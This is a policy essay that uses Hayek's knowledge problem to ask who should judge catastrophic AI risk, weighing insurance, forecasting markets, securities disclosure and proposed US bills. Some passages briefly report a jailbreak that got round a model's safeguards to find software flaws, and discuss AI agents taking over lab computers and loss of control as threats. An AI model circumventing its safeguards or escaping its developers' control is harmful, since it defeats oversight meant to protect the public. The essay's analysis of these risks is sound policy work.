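If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to claim damages, award them or pay them. An insurer could therefore sell cover against extinction for a dollar and never lose money on it. Competition would push the premium towards zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten, so no one could infer the risk from the premium.

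Governments, like private insurers, cannot cover human extinction by promising to pay, since they would not survive it. Trout (2024) accepts this but proposes that governments charge AI developers a compulsory premium that rises with the risk they create. For extinction risk, the premium would in effect be a tax, and the government could spend the money on safety beforehand.

Such a tax could make a lab more careful, but officials would have to estimate the risk before they could set it, whereas buyers and sellers set the price of tin without any official having to work it out.

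### Liability insurance

Insurance is the best argument that prices can carry knowledge of catastrophic risk, for disasters where compensation is still possible. An insurer that must compensate a lab's victims has good reason to find out how dangerous the lab is. It can charge careless labs more, require them to take precautions, or refuse to cover them. The research group LawAI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices to monitor how people drive.

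Insurance can also make people less careful, since the insurer will pay for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Trout tested whether this describes the main AI developers by imagining a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups plausibly could not have paid. Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, at $300 billion, might have been able to raise the money. The conclusion surprised Trout, who had earlier treated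 inability to pay as the industry's main problem.

His finding is stronger now that Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion. It is also compatible with the illustration, because $20 billion is one five-hundredth of $10 trillion. A lab could afford any bill that an insurer would cover and still be far too poor to pay for the worst disasters. If the illustrative firm bought $20 billion of cover for damage beyond its own means, the fair premium would be 1 per cent, or $200 million, which would add very little to the $10 billion of expected loss that its owners already face.

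Trout thinks the race between labs distorts their decisions more than any inability to pay for the harm they cause. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. Companies in a race have good reason to fix faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins them few sales. An insurer is not in the race and could require the same minimum precautions from every lab.

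Insurers now mostly avoid catastrophic AI risk. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. According to the economics publication EconoFact, the largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much insurance as they want.

Hayek noted that when a price is rigid, the other terms of a contract can still adjust, and these exclusions are an example. They show that insurers don't want to bear catastrophic losses, but an exclusion that applies equally to every lab doesn't help identify which one is most dangerous.

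Better insurance may take a long time to develop. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still lack the means to check clients' security, which would let them reduce the risk as well as price it. CSIS wants the government to start by collecting reports of AI incidents, as it does for aviation, so that insurers have data on how often incidents happen and how much they cost.

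Trout proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, designed so that a single specialised insurer covers the few major labs. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. It could refuse to cover a lab that withheld its test results, and unlike METR it would lose money if it underestimated the danger. As owners, the labs would have to pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to insist on good inspections, but they would all want low premiums too.

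This kind of insurance could work well, but it would hardly be a market in Hayek's sense, because one body of experts would use confidential files to set premiums for a handful of customers. The insurer's advantage over a regulator would be that it had money at stake, which is some protection against choosing the wrong experts.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in AI Frontiers, proposes something closer to a market. Investors would buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Each lab would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices. Investors could trade the bonds, but the surcharge would come from an index based on independent safety assessments, and the assessors would still have to get the information from the labs.

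### Estimating the cost of disasters in advance

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes making insurers estimate the cost of AI disasters, as they already do for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. The Treasury now publishes a scenario for an imaginary attack each year, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider.

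More than 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. Each insurer knows which buildings and businesses it covers, and the Treasury can add the estimates together, so a central authority can collect this dispersed knowledge without losing what matters in it.

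A similar exercise for AI would be cheap and probably worth doing. It might identify weaknesses that people could fix in advance, such as hospitals that all depend on one cloud provider. But the insurers estimate how much damage an event would do, not how likely it is. In the illustration, they could help estimate the $10 trillion in damage but not the 1 per cent probability, which is what the labs' private knowledge mostly concerns.

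Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of insurance work to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That doesn't follow if the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers must accept it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster might be global and set off further disasters, which would make it harder to model than a terrorist attack. But they note that in 2001 many people thought insurers could not cover terrorism, and insurers now cover it.

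### Forecasting markets

A forecasting market could estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests they think the event has about a 30 per cent chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, which is how Hayek expected dispersed knowledge to enter prices.

These markets work best on questions that somebody can settle soon. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported in early September that traders on the forecasting site Polymarket gave an 88.5 per cent chance that Anthropic would list its shares by 31 October. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so traders who had bet on the earlier date lost money. One miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because events with an 88.5 per cent chance don't happen about one time in nine. Over many such questions, however, money moves from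 bad forecasters to good ones, who can then bet more.

Even simple questions need careful wording. Traders also gave about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day. The company reached that value in early trading and then the shares fell back, so a contract would have to specify which moment counts. Defining "loss of control" precisely enough to settle a bet would be much harder.

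The winners of a contract on catastrophe may also be unable to spend their winnings. A trader who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction has no reason to pay 10 cents for a contract that pays only after her death. Prices can also be too high. If a contract on a disaster within ten years costs 3 cents when the true chance is 0.1 per cent, a trader who wants to correct the price has to tie up 97 cents for ten years to gain 3 cents, which is a worse return than a savings account pays.

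Traders could instead bet on warning signs, such as whether a lab will report before July that AI agents have taken over some of its computers. These bets settle quickly, and the winners can spend their money, but the people best placed to predict the outcomes work at the labs.

### Why insiders' knowledge stays out of prices

A mining company that knows its own mine has flooded can generally buy tin before the news gets out. But someone at a listed company who knows an important secret is not allowed to trade its shares on it, or pass it to a friend who will. A lab employee who used confidential test results to bet in a forecasting market would probably break her contract, and perhaps the law. The people who know most about a lab's dangers are therefore not allowed to put that knowledge into prices.

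Lawful share sales by employees are weak evidence of what they know about risk. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. A researcher who sold might have been worried about the next model or might have wanted to buy a house.

The law professor Henry Manne argued in the 1960s that insiders should be free to trade because this would make prices more accurate. The argument has some force, but an engineer who could profit from bad news about a model's safety would have a reason to keep quiet until she had traded. She might even have a reason not to fix the fault.

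Under these rules, a share price can reflect a lab's confidential knowledge only after someone has lawfully disclosed it, so prices cannot replace disclosure.

### Anthropic's securities filing

Companies that sell shares to the American public must first file a document describing the risks to investors. Anthropic's filing included its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

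On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It explained that it had judged this from its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected future models to have, not from anything its current models had done. The day before, the company had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers both expected and observed progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

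Investors thus received an important fact about AI risk in a document meant to protect their money. Anyone can read such a filing, and the company has a strong reason to keep it accurate because it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also removed its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. Officials do not vouch for what companies write either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgement on the filing's accuracy.

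People could also learn this without the filing. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic disclosed its decision, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

Investors did not seem alarmed. On 17 November, Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. It sold them for $83, and they opened at $111.50 two days later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Many things affected these prices, so nobody can tell how much the threshold mattered.

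Demand for Anthropic's shares would not show that investors had found the danger to be small. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor could therefore treat faster AI research as a reason to buy the shares, even if it also made a loss of control more likely. A rising tin price discourages the use of tin, but a rising share price makes it easier for a lab to raise money for more of the same research.

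Shareholders who became worried could do little except sell. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account, so a fall in the share price would not have forced it to change course soon. The trust is supposed to help the company balance profit against its public mission. If the trust ever makes Anthropic delay a dangerous model, it may have to act against the wishes of the investors whose trades set the share price.

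## Who should decide, if the labs know most

Insurance premiums and share prices do little to make a lab pay for the catastrophic risk it creates, so somebody has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Dickinson and Thierer use Hayek's argument to keep governments out of such decisions. But the argument depends on where the knowledge is, and for frontier AI one can turn it round:

1. The objection to a central authority holds only where the knowledge it needs is dispersed among too many people for anyone to gather.
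2. The knowledge that matters most for a loss of control inside a lab is concentrated in a handful of companies.

So the objection does not apply to steering what those companies do with their most capable models.

This counter-argument is strongest when a lab is deciding whether to let a new model help build its successor, since the lab has nearly all the facts. It is weaker for misuse, because software maintainers and chemical suppliers know things that the labs don't. Where nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, the counter-argument gives no reason to prefer the government's judgement to the lab's.

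Even if officials learn what the labs know, they can still make bad decisions. A minister could protect a company that employs many of her voters, or punish one that had criticised her. Kirzner's complaint that officials have no profits or losses to correct their mistakes applies to well-informed officials too.

### Whether regulators can learn what the labs know

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups wrote to US Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the labs' unreleased models could do (ARI 2026). They also asked for the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. A critic could fairly ask how officials without that insight would know what standards to set.

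The groups' answer was to make independent audits compulsory. Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators can move much of a lab's knowledge to a regulator, and having so few labs makes this easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. METR has six people at Anthropic. Teams of that size at ten labs would total 60 people, whereas Hayek's planner would have needed an informant in every workshop. Finding those 60 could still be hard, because Ball and Ramakrishnan expect officials' time and technical competence to remain scarce even with unlimited funding, and a lab can pay a good candidate far more than a ministry can.

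Officials can also produce their own knowledge. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024. But CAISI can test only the models that companies give it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has become dangerous.

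Some decisions also require less knowledge than others. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance*, an essay from March 2026, uses Hayek to defend Anthropic against the Pentagon, which had demanded that the company lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. The essay argues that officials should not override the engineers who know how the model fails. That is a good reason not to order a lab to drop a precaution, but it is a weaker objection to requiring one. An official who wrongly stops a safe model can allow it once she learns more, whereas forcing a dangerous model into use may do permanent damage. She may be slow to realize that she has stopped a safe model, though, because she won't see the discoveries it would have led to.

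### Those who know most also profit most

A government that relies on the labs for information may end up with rules that suit them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If even a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety drafts such a bill, lawmakers have little reason to let any lab write the rules.

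This conflict of interest does more harm if the labs make the decision than if they only supply the facts. The imaginary firm worth $1 trillion could earn $30 billion from a project that might do $10 trillion of damage. Its owners can lose only $1 trillion, so the project is worthwhile for them as long as the chance of disaster is below 3 per cent. If nobody else benefits, it is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.3 per cent. Even a firm that knew the risk exactly would therefore make the wrong decision for society if the chance were between 0.3 and 3 per cent.

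Suppose a regulator counts all the damage, but her estimate of the chance may be up to three times too high or too low. She might approve a project with a true chance of almost 0.9 per cent, or stop one with a chance of just over 0.1 per cent. Her worst mistaken approval would cost society about $60 billion on balance and her worst mistaken refusal about $20 billion, compared with about $270 billion for the firm's worst mistake. She would approve projects as dangerous as those the firm would choose only if her estimates were as low as a tenth of the true chance.

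The comparison is too favourable to the regulator, because it leaves out officials' own biases and the project's benefits to customers. If customers gained another $270 billion from the project, society should accept a risk of up to 3 per cent, and the firm's decision would be exactly right.

### Costs that no regulator sees

Knowledge of what customers gain from a model is dispersed in the way Hayek described. If a regulator delays a model by three months, a hospital may wait longer for better triage and a two-person company may lose the product it had planned to build. Each knows roughly what it has lost, but nobody can add up all the losses. The labs' knowledge of the risks doesn't help with that calculation, so the counter-argument doesn't answer the objection.

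A regulator can reduce these drawbacks by choosing rules that affect fewer people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could affect someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such laws could cover millions of harmless uses. A limit on what a lab does with an unreleased model doesn't directly affect these users, although it may delay later models they would have wanted.

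If the regulator blocks releases or stops development altogether, users will lose something of value, and she has to estimate how much. Prices can help, because what customers pay for a model is a minimum estimate of what it is worth to them, though the price reveals little about the risk of a catastrophe.

### Hayek's halfway house

A government that doubts its own judgement could leave the decisions to the labs. Hayek equated this kind of delegation to an organised industry with monopoly. He called it a halfway house that many people talk about but few like when they see it.

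Although the labs are rivals, a lab that risks losing control of its AI decides for everyone, much as a central planner would. A customer who dislikes one chatbot can buy another, but switching suppliers doesn't protect anyone from that risk. People who have never bought anything from the lab face the same danger as its customers.

Having several labs can even make matters worse. Suppose five labs each consider the same dangerous step, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The labs could lower this by agreeing that none will act until all judge the step safe. But they would then be an organised industry planning on everyone's behalf, the arrangement that Hayek thought few people like.

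It also does poorly on his test of which arrangement makes fuller use of existing knowledge. Each lab would use what it knows about its own models but would have no duty to consult software maintainers or the public. Rival labs also keep much of what they know from each other.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best case for relying on competition. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which labs copy each other's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

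Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem right for the company. He also objects that Anthropic is meanwhile racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The mechanism is also limited because recruits can reward only what they have heard about. A lab that monitors its internal models badly won't lose candidates over it if the facts stay inside the company. Amodei doesn't rely on the race alone, since he also wants legislation.

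### Nineteen days in June

The US government had already intervened against Amodei's company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a government letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, while only selected users had access to the more powerful Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone.

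The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

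The government's side came from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A senior official complained that the company had been reckless in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

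The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals in general. The department did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives its weights or code. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

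Officials had some information when they acted. Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A report from Amazon about the jailbreak apparently prompted the order, according to Transformer, which found no formal test or agreed threshold behind the order. The order may have been a reasonable response to what officials knew, but outsiders could not judge this because they had only the company's description of the jailbreak and some anonymous remarks about the danger.

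On 27 June, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. The intervention may have made Fable 5 safer, though Anthropic might have added the classifier anyway. It also left people who used Fable 5 for harmless work without it for 19 days.

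The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the effect on other labs. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Yet the executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing and called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Besides the gap in knowledge between the labs and everyone else, there was now one between the government and the public.

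The James Madison Institute warned of a similar danger, that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a tool of political power. It prefers voluntary testing, in which labs might give CAISI a new model a few weeks before release. Events in June give the warning some support. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. But Congress had not created a choke point. Officials used export law, so declining to pass an AI law had not removed the danger. Voluntary testing before release would also miss the models that labs never release.

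### Regulating the company

A law could instead apply to companies above a certain size, whatever models they build. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this to bank regulation. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong in the company, while a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

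They argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train. In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. The bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason before answering, so their ability depended partly on how much compute they used for each question.

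A law could regulate dangerous abilities directly, but that would give companies a reason not to look for them. Some dangers also involve more than one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a lab with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two would not be if they worked together.

With a spending threshold, a regulator can check whether a company is covered without understanding its models, and if it is, she has the legal right to ask which models exist. This avoids the circularity that Kwon and Casper describe, in which she has to know about a model before she can demand information about it. But the threshold would miss a small company that discovered or stole a much cheaper method. It also settles only which companies must answer to the regulator, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave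 open what she should require of them.

### How long to slow down

Amodei is more specific about requirements and names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is his waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop the next one. He would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release through a well-defined process if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

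Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei agree that the labs should not decide alone. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

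He supports a waiting period but thinks it would achieve too little. The project's model gives these median estimates, all very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has promised to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

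Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

These proposals require very different amounts of knowledge. To enforce a waiting period, an official has to know when the lab finished training a model and whether it is much more capable than the last one. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that labs use for AI research, which mainly requires counting chips and checking what they are used for. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That requires judging whether safety has kept up, which no one can yet do reliably. The case for rules about things officials can count is stronger when the science is weaker, even though such rules also stop some harmless research.

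Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government power to block models. He expects contested judgements and many huge problems, but thinks government control is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

### What three bills expect a regulator to know

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much the regulator would have to find out for herself:

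| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government decides | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, whether to block a release, and limits on how fast AI progresses | Almost as much as the lab does |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve an advanced model before its release | Whether a model is safe enough, judging from other people's tests |
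| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Which verifiers to trust, and when their findings are bad enough to act on |

The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious plan for giving evaluators knowledge of AI models. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they could learn about models that the public never sees. CAISI could also limit either the growth of a company's AI capabilities or the inputs used to develop its models. Limiting inputs seems more practical because growth is hard to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so if the law had set a limit of 1.5 times, the company and the regulator could each have cited a plausible analysis to support their position.

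Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator who couldn't tell whether a model was safe could withhold approval, so the company would have a strong reason to produce convincing evidence. But the regulator would also face pressure from everyone who wanted the model, and might approve it based on evidence they did not fully understand.

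The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to outside experts, so it faces Hayek's problem of selecting them. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the original version from July 2026 set requirements that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Timing is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace. If the labs all kept up that pace, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they previously made in three years. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, so she might have it well before she had evaluators who could tell her when to use it.

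### Knowing a risk and having the right to impose it

The owner of a chemical plant knows better than anyone in the nearby town how likely a leak is, but that doesn't entitle him to decide how much risk of poisoning the townspeople should accept. They should have a say because they would breathe the gas, even if they don't know how the plant works. Similarly, a lab's knowledge is a good reason to question its staff closely before deciding, but it doesn't give the lab the right to expose everyone else to a catastrophe.

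Transformer criticised the June order but still took this view, arguing that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Anthropic accepted much the same principle on the day it switched off its models. AP reported the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

*The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* proposes that the state set general rules and prohibit the most dangerous uses, while experts make the technical judgements. This division works well when officials can set a limit that experts can measure, such as the amount of lead allowed in drinking water. A legislature could similarly limit a lab to a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each year, but nobody could establish whether the lab had complied. Elected politicians would still have to choose among cruder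 rules, such as waiting periods and compute caps, and take responsibility for the remaining risk.

Officials do not automatically have the right to decide either. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully impose compulsory licensing unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. The Center for American Progress fears that a president acting in secret could give his own party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company that competes with one his family has invested in. It wants the government to disclose any restrictions on a model, and it wants courts to be able to review them and Congress to be able to overturn them.

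These safeguards would also improve the government's knowledge. If Commerce had published its reasons in June, security specialists could have told it whether the flaws in the demonstration were as minor as Anthropic claimed. Some details might have been too dangerous to publish, but a judge could have examined those in private.

Even a well-designed American law would give no say to most of the people at risk. An AI catastrophe could kill people in Brazil and India, who have no vote in American elections. A slowdown agreed with China, as Lifland proposes, would involve one more government but still exclude most of the world.
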